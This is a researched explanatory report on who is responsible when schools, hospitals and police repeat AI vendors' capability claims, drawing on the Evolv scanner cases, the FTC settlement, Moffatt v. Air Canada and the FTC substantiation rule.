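# When schools, hospitals, insurers and governments repeat AI vendors' claims to the public

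## Vendors, deployers and the public: who says what to whom

Schools, hospitals, insurers and government agencies buy AI products, use them on people who took no part in the purchase, and describe the products to those same people. A hospital tells patients on its website how well its new software reads scans; a city tells residents what its cameras can recognise. The description often comes from the seller, which built and tested the product, and the institution may never have checked it. If the description proves false, it is not obvious who should be held responsible, because much of the law on misleading claims deals with a seller and a customer, and here an institution stands between the seller and the public.

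### The parties and the claim

A vendor is a company that makes or sells an AI product. A deployer is an organisation, such as a school district, hospital, insurer or public agency, that uses the product on or for other people.

"Deployer" is a recent legal term. Yesiltuna (2026) traces it to the European Union's AI Act, whose drafters first used "user". EU legislation had used "deployer" only once before, in a non-binding passage of a directive on payments. The change removed an ambiguity, since the "user" of a school's camera system might be a guard or the district. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as any person, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use. The Act's closest term for a vendor is "provider", which means whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own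 name. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, an explanatory note to the Act, adds that a system may affect people other than its deployer. Here, "the public" means those people, including parents, pupils, patients, policyholders and citizens.

A capability claim is a statement about how well or how safely a product works, such as an accuracy rate or just the phrase "detects weapons". A deployer makes a repeated claim when it passes a vendor's capability claim on to the public, in the vendor's words or its own. An announcement that says only that the deployer has bought an AI product is not a repeated claim.

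### From the vendor to the parent

In an invented case, a vendor sells a camera system to a school district and states on its website and in its sales presentation that the system detects guns with 99% accuracy. The figure comes from the vendor's own testing, which nobody at the district has seen. In August the superintendent writes to families: "Our new camera system detects guns with 99% accuracy."

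AI weapons detection software scans footage from a school's existing cameras, labels the objects in each frame, and forwards any image that seems to show a gun to a remote centre, where a person checks it before an alert goes to the police. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) names Omnilert, VOLT AI and ZeroEyes as the main suppliers, and reports that there appear to be no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapons detection works, in schools or anywhere else. A district that quotes a percentage for how well its system works has very probably taken it from the seller. Many districts could be repeating such figures. Vilcarino's *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (2026) reports a spring 2026 Education Week survey in which 25% of school leaders said their schools or districts used AI camera monitoring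 to detect threats or fights, though only 157 district leaders and principals took part.

The wording of the claim barely changes between the sales presentation and the letter, but the parent is in a much weaker position than the district to question it. When the vendor speaks to the district, both sides know that a sale is under way. The district can ask for the test report, compare a rival product, insist on a trial, write the figure into the contract, or decline to buy. The parent who opens the letter can do none of this. She may not even learn that a vendor produced the number, because the superintendent wrote "our system" without naming the company.

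Many parents and patients say they have little input into how schools and healthcare providers use AI. *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes a February 2026 poll of 1,511 public school parents, in which 57% said that nobody had asked for their views on AI use in schools and 47% said that their child's school had given them no information about its AI policy. The Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports a June 2026 survey in which 53% of US adults thought they had little or no say over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care, and 46% did not know whether one ever had.

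Refusing is harder still. A parent who distrusts the cameras can move house or pay for a private school. Some legislators would narrow the choice further. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) described bills in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island that would require weapons detection at the entrances of every public school. The Georgia bill, which had passed one chamber by March 2026, would allow ordinary metal detectors instead of AI, but the school would make that choice. A person applying for a public benefit usually has no other agency to turn to if she distrusts the software.

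People also trust teachers and nurses more than salespeople. In the December 2025 poll reported in Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*, 75% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of nurses as high or very high. The figure was 57% for doctors, 7% for car salespeople and 5% for telemarketers. High school teachers and police officers received more favourable than unfavourable ratings, while advertising practitioners and business executives received more unfavourable ones.

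Gallup asked about occupations, however, and trust in teachers may not extend to a letter from a district office. Trust also seems lower when it comes to AI. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 US adults in 2023 and found that 65.8% had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly. Respondents who trusted the system in general had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI, whereas knowing something about medical AI made no measurable difference. People may therefore be judging the institution rather than the technology.

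Nong and Platt did not ask about vendors, so their figures cannot show whether people trust a hospital more than the company that supplies it. A British survey, reported in Health Tech World's *NHS most trusted for responsible AI use in UK*, came closer to that comparison. It found that 63% of citizens trusted the National Health Service to use AI responsibly, compared with 60% for retailers and 54% for technology companies. A software firm commissioned the survey. People probably do trust the institution more than the seller, but on questions of AI the difference may be much smaller than the gap between nurses and telemarketers.

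### Three questions that are easily confused

"Who is liable when the AI is wrong?" can mean at least three things, and answering one may not help with the others.

One question is who is responsible for a false statement about the product. In the invented case, the 99% figure is false and parents have relied on it, perhaps by dropping their demand for metal detectors. Someone may be held responsible for the figure even if no one ever brings a gun into the building and the cameras never raise an alarm.

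Another question is who is responsible for harm that the product causes or fails to prevent. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a 16-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, wounded others and then killed himself. Omnilert's gun detection was running at the time but raised no alert before the shooting; the company told Undark that no camera running the software had the weapon in view. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) describes a lawsuit that a survivor, Antonyous Henin, filed in May 2026 against Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. Some of his claims concern the harm. He alleges that the design was defective, that Omnilert failed to warn of the system's limits, and that the installer placed or configured the cameras carelessly. Other claims concern the marketing, which had promised detection "before a shot is fired" and "unparalleled reliability". A jury could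 find the advertising misleading even if it decided that the software worked as well as any such software can, or it could find the advertising fair but the cameras badly placed.

The remaining question is who is responsible for false output, meaning something untrue that the product itself produces. In October 2025, an Omnilert system in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a crumpled bag of Doritos as a possible gun, and police handcuffed the student who was holding it. The false alert does not show that anyone had made a false statement about the system, because even a very accurate detector will sometimes raise a false alarm.

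The best-known ruling on false output involves Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, a passenger could buy a ticket, travel, and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the same answer, passengers could not claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused him a partial refund.

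In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website". Applying the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, he found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and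 fees.

This was a modest case. Moffatt had no lawyer, Air Canada offered no evidence about what sort of chatbot it was running, and the tribunal's rulings do not bind the courts. The commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on Barry Sookman's blog calls it an incremental development from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Moffatt's case also differs from the school district's in three important ways. Nobody had told Moffatt how reliable the chatbot was. The false information concerned Air Canada's own fares, which the airline knew better than anyone, whereas the district does not know whether the 99% figure is right. And Rivers based the duty of care on a commercial relationship, which a public school does not have with a parent. Still, his sentence about the website, read literally, would cover a vendor's accuracy figure that a district had posted on its own website.

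### The bodies of law

Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead the people they deal with. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version. The FTC's *Advertising and Marketing Basics* says that advertisers must tell the truth, must not deceive people or treat them unfairly, and must have evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, for what they claim. States have their own statutes, and Henin is seeking triple damages under Tennessee's.

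Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness towards someone to whom they owed care. Negligent misrepresentation, the basis of the Moffatt ruling, applies the same idea to statements. Strict liability doesn't require carelessness, and the EU has chosen it for defective products. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that a new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, now including AI and other software, and that member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026.

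Medical device regulation controls what a company may sell for a medical purpose, and a public agency must agree before many devices can be sold. Regulators judge a device against its intended use, which they work out partly from how the company promotes it. The EU's AI Act similarly bases an AI system's "intended purpose" on the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents, but not on a deployer's letters to the public.

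Conflict-of-interest rules apply to people who have a duty to make decisions in the interest of patients or the public but also stand to gain from a vendor, such as a hospital executive who owns the vendor's shares. Depending on the rule, they must disclose the tie, stay out of decisions about the vendor, or end the tie.

Procurement rules govern how public bodies choose suppliers and what goes into the contract. They apply before the institution has said anything to the public, while the vendor still wants the sale and the buyer can ask for evidence.

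### Four candidate answers

One option is to hold the vendor alone responsible for the 99% figure. The vendor chose the test, holds the results and profits from the number, while the district has no laboratory and perhaps nobody on staff who could read a test report. Medicine has a similar imbalance. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), an account of a talk by the law professor Michelle Mello and her collaborator Neel Guha, contrasts drugs, which go through official approval, with medical AI tools, which their developers test themselves. If the vendor must pay for a false figure, it has a reason to correct it for every customer at once.

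The case for holding the deployer alone responsible is that the parent never heard from the vendor, and the school district chose whether to make the claim and how to phrase it. People also expect the institution to have checked the claim. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, patients thought the health system or their own clinician was responsible for judging whether an algorithm was safe to use.

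Another option is shared responsibility, which developers and health professionals in the same interviews mostly preferred. The parent was misled because the vendor supplied a false figure and the district gave it an audience and credibility. If either one carries the whole burden, the other has little reason to be careful. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when people sue for discrimination in decisions that automated systems materially influenced. The law concerns decisions, not statements about products, but a court could divide fault for a statement in the same way. Vendors and deployers can also divide the cost by contract, and Mello advises hospitals to use their bargaining power so that developers carry a fair share. Such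 a contract settles who ultimately pays, but not whom a misled patient can sue.

The last party that might be held responsible for a repeated claim is the regulator that allowed it. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* lists the approving regulator, along with the physician, the hospital and the developer, among those who might be held responsible when medical AI harms a patient, and the same reasoning applies to claims about a product. An agency that reviews a product can demand the raw data, which a district or a parent cannot, and once it has allowed a claim, everyone who repeats or relies on it has good reason to stop checking. But this only applies where such an agency exists. A hospital that repeats wording reviewed by a device regulator can point to that regulator. The school district has no equivalent, since according to Blad, no federal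 agency in the United States even tracks the use of AI weapons detection in schools.

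## How a vendor's claim becomes a deployer's statement

Reporters have used public-records laws to obtain emails between American school districts and Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company that sells walk-through weapons scanners. The emails show, sometimes day by day, how sales material became statements to school boards and parents. Companies that sell surveillance technology to the police work in much the same way.

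### Letters, press releases, talking points and praise

The simplest method is for the vendor to write the deployer's statement. When the school district of Clovis, New Mexico, bought Evolv's scanners for $345,000, the company sent it template letters to parents, according to The Intercept (2023), which cited emails obtained by the research publication IPVM. Evolv's marketing director said that customers who announce nothing often face "misinformation by local media and critics", and offered to prevent this by "helping you craft the story". Hospitals can also put a manufacturer's text on their websites.

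A vendor can also draft a press release for the deployer to issue. Flock Safety, which sells cameras that read number plates, gave police press officers a release with blanks to fill in when they solved a crime. In the opening, the department announces that it has solved the crime, which the officer is to name, "with the help of their Flock Safety camera system". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reproduced the release in an article on police as advertisers.

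In Clovis, the vendor, Evolv, issued a press release quoting Loran Hill, the district's senior director of operations, who said that the scanner "can tell the difference between threats and most of the everyday items" that people bring to school. In an email the same month about the scanners' use at the school prom, Hill wrote, "We all learnt a lot about clutch purses."

Talking points prepare officials to speak at board meetings or to reporters. ShotSpotter, which sells microphones that listen for gunfire, told investors in its 2021 annual report that it worked closely with many customers to help them "communicate the success of ShotSpotter" to local media, as EFF noted. Vendors also collect praise from one deployer to show to others. Evolv's page for schools offers case studies of districts such as Salem-Keizer in Oregon and Florence 1 in South Carolina.

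Finally, a sales contract can include a publicity clause that lets the vendor name the customer or commits the customer to a joint announcement. In Clovis, Evolv simply asked by email whether it could mention the sale in its earnings report. It then held the announcement until 9 May 2023, in time for its first-quarter results.

### What Evolv claimed

Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry through it, as Ferguson (2024) explained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Ferguson was one of the FTC commissioners who approved the case against Evolv. If the scanner raises an alarm, staff see on a tablet where the object is and search the person.

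In 2021 Evolv's then chief executive, Peter George, said the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", the BBC reported. The company also claimed that Express screened visitors ten times faster than metal detectors and cut labour costs by up to 70%, according to DataGuidance's summary of the FTC's case.

Evolv said that outsiders had confirmed its claims, and promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

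In a press release on 20 February 2024, Evolv named Britain's National Protective Security Authority among testers that had found Express "highly effective at detecting firearms". The BBC discovered that the authority does not do this kind of testing. Evolv then changed the wording, as Silicon UK reports in *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. Claims about testing are especially easy to repeat, because a superintendent who would hesitate to vouch for a detection rate may feel safe telling parents that a government has tested the product.

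### Charlotte-Mecklenburg and the missing Glock

Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina agreed to pay $4.9 million to put scanners in 21 high schools for four years, after counting 23 guns on its campuses in four months. Vice's *‘The Least Safe Day’* (2022) uses almost 2,000 emails to reconstruct what happened next.

In mid-January 2022, before the purchase, chief operations officer Brian Schultz asked Evolv's salesman for information about other customers. He wanted the district's communications team to start developing "our own messaging" from the technology's success elsewhere. Eleven days later, a purchasing agent spoke to the school district in Spartanburg, South Carolina, which had used the scanners since 2019. Spartanburg had never found a weapon with them, but thought they deterred students from bringing any. In a test, the scanners had detected a Glock pistol only after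 staff raised the sensitivity to level D, on a scale from A to F. Spartanburg normally used the less sensitive level C, and staff still had to search about a quarter of students by hand.

Schultz and the district's police chief received the agent's notes, but the district used Evolv's information, not Spartanburg's, in its later presentations to the school board and parents.

The scanners went into the first schools in March. Evolv's sales and marketing staff regularly joined email threads about how to answer reporters and worried employees. In May, one principal wrote that binders and notebooks were setting off the alarm for almost every child, and that with all her staff at the front doors it was "probably the least safe day" at the school. In public, the district called the scanners a success because it had found only seven guns from January to June. But the number of guns found had started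 falling months before the scanners arrived. Over the whole school year, staff found one gun with a scanner and 30 by other means, although that comparison is slightly unfair because the scanners ran only from March.

The district also went further than its vendor, Evolv, in its claims about mass shootings. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, the chair of the school board told worried parents that a body scanner would not have stopped it. The communications team then wrote a template for such replies that omitted the chair's point and listed the scanners as a measure against mass shootings. Evolv's chief executive had hinted at something similar in interviews, but when Vice asked directly, the company conceded that scanners do not prevent mass shootings.

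A district spokeswoman told Vice that students and staff had responded in an "overwhelmingly positive manner". She added that the district had known umbrellas, binders and some laptops would set off alarms and had accepted the inconvenience. Evolv replied that it was completely transparent with customers about the system's limits, and that customers tested the product and talked to each other before buying. The district's leaders had talked to other customers and knew about the Glock before they signed the contract, but they did not tell parents about it.

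Evolv later used the district's one find in its publicity. George told investors the scanner had caught a student with a loaded handgun and that "thankfully a potential tragedy was avoided". The Charlotte police told Vice they had no information suggesting the student planned to use the gun. In March 2023 an Evolv saleswoman travelled to Charlotte with a senior official from Louisville, Kentucky, who was considering the scanners for her district.

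### Louisville's board proposal

Louisville Public Media's *How a tech company steered JCPS into a multimillion-dollar weapons detection deal* describes how Katy DeFerrari, chief of staff of Jefferson County Public Schools, worked on a presentation to the school board with Jennifer Tuggle, a saleswoman for the weapons detection company. The two emailed almost daily for two weeks. DeFerrari asked Tuggle for talking points on how the technology differed from metal detectors. She also asked the company, which stood to earn millions from the sale, to list its product's limitations.

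On 25 April 2023 DeFerrari told the board that large numbers of students could pass through quickly without emptying their backpacks. She also disclosed that laptops, water bottles and umbrellas set off the alarm. The proposal described only Evolv's technology, but she rarely named the company, so board members would have had trouble telling which points came from it.

One of them, Chris Kolb, objected that there was "little to no research" on whether it worked. Three days after the meeting, Tuggle wrote to DeFerrari that she hoped to "squash this inaccuracy". She attached Evolv blog posts, offered to send a security consultant or a satisfied customer to speak, and cited a designation from the US Department of Homeland Security. The department grants that designation after reviewing information from the company, and does not necessarily test the product. DeFerrari did not reply by email.

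An Evolv reseller later won a two-year contract worth $11.7 million. The district called the process fair, and its spokeswoman said that with any product "much of the information presented to the Board would come from vendors", along with the district's own research. That is probably true of most school districts, so a board may be relying on a vendor's information even when it hears only from its own staff.

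### The FTC's case

The FTC sued Evolv on 26 November 2024 and announced a settlement the same day. It alleged that Evolv had falsely told customers that its Express scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, and beat metal detectors on accuracy, speed and cost. Some of the evidence came from schools. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a school's scanners had reportedly missed. After officials there raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

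Some deployers had already publicly contradicted the company. The BBC had reported on a stabbing at a New York school that used the scanners. Afterward, the superintendent of Utica's schools at the time said, "It truly, truly does not find knives."

Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The settlement took effect on 5 December 2024, when a federal magistrate judge signed the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Evolv may no longer make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or testing unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. The restriction also applies to "assisting others in making" such claims and to claims made through endorsements. That wording would cover template letters and help with a board presentation, but not a claim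 that a district wrote without the company's help.

Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice, but it paid no penalty. The cancellation offer covered schools and districts that had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. It excluded any that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after deploying the first ones. Presumably these customers had been better placed to judge the product. Charlotte-Mecklenburg appears to have signed too early to qualify, and Louisville too late. The offer applied to 237 scanners, about 4% of those in use, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024).

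The commissioners disagreed about even this limited right. Holyoak (2024) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC had no power to create it. She pointed out that the contracts contained no right to cancel, so without the new right Evolv could have pursued a school that left early for the full term's fees. Ferguson thought the FTC was at the very edge of its authority but still within it.

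The FTC brought its case only against Evolv and treated the schools as deceived customers. Holyoak wrote that the case also protected the children whose safety depended on the scanners. But the order does not require anyone to tell parents about it, or require schools to correct their own letters and web pages.

Evolv's announcement included a section headed "What Parents Should Know", in which its marketing chief assured parents that "our technology works and continues to help protect students every day". The company's interim chief executive said that the inquiry was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. The FTC had sued over advertising, but its case relied on times the scanners had missed weapons, so the settlement gave parents little reason to feel reassured.

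### Upper Darby's letter

The Upper Darby school district, near Philadelphia, was preparing to use Evolv's scanners when the FTC announced its case. In September 2024 someone had found a loaded gun and an AR-style magazine at its high school. Parents pleaded for scanners, and the board voted unanimously for a $1.1 million system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Upper Darby approves $1.1 million weapons detection system after finding AR-style magazine* (2024). The superintendent, Daniel McGarry, told the public that the scanner is "not a metal detector" in Fox 29's *Weapons detection system could be installed in Upper Darby School District*.

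Upper Darby School District's web page *Evolv Update* (2024) includes an undated letter to the community from the district's director of public safety, Anthony Vaughn. He referred to the board's vote on 24 September and expected delivery in two to three weeks, so he probably wrote it before the FTC sued Evolv, though the company had disclosed the FTC's investigation a year earlier. The district also posted a notice above the letter that the scanners would start on Wednesday 11 December. It must have done so about two weeks after the FTC announced the lawsuit, but it did not mention the case and left the letter in place.

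Several of Vaughn's descriptions closely match claims the FTC had challenged. The allegations below come from the FTC's announcement, DataGuidance's summary and a passage of the complaint that EFF quoted.

| Upper Darby's letter | The FTC's allegations against Evolv |
|---|---|
| Express "is not a metal detector" | This is "solely a marketing distinction", since the scanners detect only metallic objects |
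| It can process "2,000 people per hour per lane" | Evolv misrepresented how much faster Express was than metal detectors |
| It "distinguishes between personal items and potential weapons" | It missed weapons and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles |
| It offers "a touchless, frictionless screening process" | Evolv advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand |

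The speed figure matches Evolv's sales pitch to Clovis, in which the company said one lane could scan up to 2,000 children an hour. At that rate, the four lanes at the high school's main entrance could scan all 6,000 students at Upper Darby's three secondary schools in 45 minutes. Officials expected scanning at the high school alone to take 40 to 60 minutes, so they do not seem to have planned around the number in the letter.

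Vaughn also warned of false alarms and of delays in the first few months, and described tables on which students would pass binders, laptops, umbrellas and glasses cases around the scanner. A careful reader could have worked out that the scanner did not reliably tell a binder from a weapon, but Vaughn did not tell parents this directly.

McGarry told CBS News (*Philadelphia-area school district leader reflects on new AI safety system*, 2025) that by the end of the school year the scanners had found seven knives or box cutters, two sets of brass knuckles and seven pepper sprays. He said there was no evidence that students had meant to use them. These figures do not show how many weapons the scanners missed, but at least they came from the district's own schools.

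### After the settlement

Most schools that could leave Evolv stayed. Evolv (2025) announced that 60 of the 65 eligible customers had kept their contracts, including four that had added scanners. Some were satisfied, including a Pennsylvania district whose safety coordinator praised the scanners in the announcement. But a school might also have stayed because it had already trained its staff and had no replacement for the scanners. All five that cancelled asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year.

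Some districts publicly defended the product. Columbus City Schools in Ohio said it still had confidence in the scanners and had no record of anyone bringing a gun through them into its high schools, according to Denver7. The lack of a record doesn't show that no guns got through, because a gun that passed unnoticed would not have been recorded. The statement also covered only guns. NBC Chicago reported a stabbing at a Columbus high school in April 2023, two months after the district signed its contract.

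Government Technology noted that Baltimore's school system had signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal with Evolv earlier in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating the company. Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* quotes a school safety director as saying "this is about saving kids". A fund affiliated with Hunterbrook stood to gain if Evolv's shares rose.

Evolv's business with schools has grown since. The FTC stated in its complaint that the scanners were in more than 800 schools. In a May 2026 brochure, Evolv (2026) claims that they are in more than 1,300 school buildings and screen about 850,000 students every day. The brochure includes customer reviews by school officials. One is about greeting students in the morning, which has little to do with detection. In another, the security manager of a South Carolina charter school states that with the tablets "we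 know exactly where the issue is located". This is a claim about what the product can do, and other districts that read the brochure will hear it from a school rather than from the seller.

### Coaching the police

In 2026 an activist shared a guide in which Flock advises police on how to speak to city councils. Flock urges them to "own the narrative before someone else does", according to 404 Media's *‘Own the Narrative’*. Flock advises police to brief city managers and council members before the public can comment, bring a "carefully scripted presentation", and move the discussion from the price of the cameras to "the cost of unresolved crime". Flock also recommends not trying to refute the charge of mass surveillance, saying that opponents will not change their minds.

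This is mostly advice about persuasion, and much of it contains no capability claim for the police to repeat. It is better than the fill-in press release in one respect, because it encourages police to present local results that a council can check. Flock holds up the police in Richmond, California, as a model because they avoided "generalized claims about effectiveness" and presented two and a half years of local results, including 274 arrests and 259 recovered vehicles. The council reinstated the cameras by four votes to three. The local figures do not show how many of the arrests police would have made without the cameras.

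Flock did not immediately respond to 404 Media. The company generally answers critics, in the guide and elsewhere, by saying that many people oppose its cameras because they do not understand how the technology works or what rules govern it. It has told cities that recent headlines about it reflect an "era of unprecedented misinformation". Some police departments have also praised the cameras strongly. EFF reported that Tulsa's department compared them to turning on the lights for the first time.

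Sarah T. Hamid of EFF told 404 Media that in these debates "the vendor controls the facts, and city staff are rarely positioned to challenge them". Both 404 Media and the activist had watched police use the recommended tactics at council meetings. It is hard to know how much Flock's coaching mattered, because a police chief who wants new cameras would probably brief the council early anyway.

EFF took up the subject again in *Selling Safety* (February 2026), which cites the Evolv case alongside disputes over gunshot detection and face recognition. It also links to pages where Flock, Motorola Solutions and Axon offer to help police apply for grants. That help may be another way for vendors' claims to spread, since applicants usually have to explain why the product is worth funding. EFF also links to sample public-records requests for tracing such claims. EFF campaigns against police surveillance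 and its examples are mostly failures, so they are weak evidence of how often police repeat accurate claims.

### Why officials repeat claims

Even officials with no financial stake in a vendor have reasons to repeat its claims. In Upper Darby and Charlotte-Mecklenburg, staff had found guns, and frightened parents wanted to know what the schools would do. A law professor told The Intercept that salespeople exploit this "real, genuine fear". An official who has just bought scanners in response can reassure parents by describing what the scanners detect, but will find it much harder to mention the false alarms.

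Officials also have to defend what they bought. Evolv's contracts ran for several years, and before the settlement schools could not cancel them. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, Schultz asked for help with publicity while still arranging the purchase, so he was judging the product and preparing to promote it at the same time. EFF argues that police departments want to show voters they are doing something about crime and must justify their spending.

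Vendors keep much of the evidence for their claims, so a school district cannot verify some of the numbers it is given. Evolv, for example, told Vice that customers in its data programme, about 30% of its users, had detected 30,000 guns in the first half of 2022. Vice calculated that this was roughly 90 guns per scanner, which it found startling for venues that had long checked their visitors.

Parents have even less information, because both Evolv and Charlotte-Mecklenburg refused to disclose the sensitivity settings in use, citing student safety. The concern is reasonable because somebody who knew the setting might try to exploit it. But Spartanburg's experience suggests that the setting determines whether the scanner detects a common handgun.

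School districts seldom employ anyone to test security equipment. Vice found no email in which Charlotte-Mecklenburg asked for more information on how the scanners worked, and the district's main enquiries were a conversation with Spartanburg and a visit there. Lack of expertise is only a partial excuse, because Spartanburg had checked the central claim with one pistol and a scanner, and Charlotte-Mecklenburg had the result in writing weeks before it switched on its own scanners.

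## What a capability claim asserts and what evidence would support it

Spartanburg learned from a single pistol that its scanners could miss a Glock. Showing that a scanner detects 99% of guns would take far more testing, and anyone who states such a figure implies that someone has done that testing. American advertising law has had a rule about such claims for half a century. The FTC wrote it for advertisers, and it may or may not bind a school district, but it is a useful guide to the evidence a claim needs.

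### The reasonable basis rule

In a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer, the FTC decided that an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for claims about how a product performs. The FTC reasoned that consumers should not have to take "an economic gamble" to learn whether a product works (BBB National Programs, *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*, 2021). According to a law review note, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an advertiser without such a basis broke the law even if the claim was true.

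The FTC's (1984) policy statement on substantiation explains the rule more fully. An objective claim, meaning one that evidence could confirm or refute, implies that the speaker has a reasonable basis for it. Customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the speaker had no such basis, so a speaker without one misleads them about the evidence even when the product works. In the invented school district, the superintendent's sentence about 99% accuracy therefore claims both that the cameras are accurate and that somebody has good grounds for the number.

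The advertiser must have the evidence before publishing the claim. Evidence obtained later does not undo the violation, but the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to sue or how broad an order to seek, which makes the rule less harsh on a company whose claim was right all along.

The amount of evidence a claim needs depends on six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. For a weapons scanner, most of these factors support a demanding standard. A false claim could let a gun into a school, and walking unloaded guns through a scanner costs little compared with a contract worth millions. For other claims, the cost of evidence may support a lower standard, because requiring a large trial for every useful statement would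 keep some true information from the public.

For health and safety claims, the FTC usually expects competent and reliable scientific evidence, which means tests that qualified people have run and evaluated objectively, using methods their field accepts. A speaker who mentions a particular kind of evidence must have at least that much, so anyone who says "tests prove" a claim must have tests that prove it.

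### Claims and puffery

Some praise needs no evidence. The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) says the agency generally will not pursue subjective claims about such things as taste or appearance, or puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. A district that calls its new cameras "fantastic" has probably made no testable claim.

But context can turn exaggeration into a claim. The FTC rejected one company's argument that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, because alongside the company's other inflated claims, the phrase would make buyers readier to believe that the antenna was better than its rivals. The FTC also considers how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand the words. "Unparalleled reliability", a phrase from Omnilert's marketing, might be puffery in a printer advertisement, but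 parents whose school has just found a gun could reasonably take it more literally.

"Detects weapons" is an objective claim even though it contains no number, because anyone with permission could test it by carrying a weapon past the system. "We believe our schools are safer" is an opinion, but the FTC can challenge an opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misrepresents the basis for it, or if the audience reasonably takes it as a statement of fact.

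If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This matters for accuracy figures because they are often ambiguous.

### What the usual numbers count

To judge a figure, a reader needs to know what it measures, what it was compared with, which people or cases were tested, and who did the counting. Common claims are based on different measures and need different evidence to support them.

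| Claim | What it counts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "99% accurate" | All correct results, including every harmless person who sets off no alarm | Separate detection and false alarm rates for the kind of people the site screens |
| "Detects 95% of guns" | Alarms among people who carry guns | Staged tests with common guns, in ordinary bags, at the setting in daily use |
| "1% false alarms" | Alarms among people who carry no weapon | A count on ordinary days, at the same setting as the detection test |
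| "Saves two hours per shift" | Working time with the product and without it | A timed comparison of similar staff that includes time spent correcting errors |
| "Saves lives" | Deaths compared with what would otherwise have happened | A comparison with similar patients or schools that lacked the product |

Detection and false alarm rates should be reported together because a more sensitive scanner usually flags more weapons and more harmless items such as binders. A vendor could truthfully quote the detection rate from a high-sensitivity setting and the false alarm rate from a low one, but no school could get both rates at the same time.

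The unit of counting can change the impression just as much. Tortus, which works on AI-written clinical notes, announced in *Hardening The Shell* that its correction system removed 93% of the hallucinations it detected (false or misleading statements produced by an AI model). The share of notes without hallucinations rose from 34% to 86%, which is a large improvement. But a patient who saw only the 93% figure would be unlikely to guess that about one note in seven still contained a hallucination.

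Comparisons also need care. Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose AI summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff, announced that fewer than 0.1% of its summaries contained a severe hallucination. It contrasted this with studies that had found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' medical records. A medical record is much longer than a summary and has more room for mistakes, and the company's definition of a "severe hallucination" may differ from the studies' definition of a "serious factual error". The company also said that users saved 30 minutes to two hours per shift, but did not explain who had measured this or how.

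### "99% accurate" in a school of 1,500

Suppose a scanner raises an alarm for 99% of people who carry a gun and 1% of people who do not. It is used at a school with 1,500 pupils that is open 180 days a year, so it checks 270,000 arrivals a year. Suppose also that pupils bring a gun on two of those occasions. For comparison, staff across all of Charlotte-Mecklenburg's schools found 31 guns in one school year, though they may have missed others.

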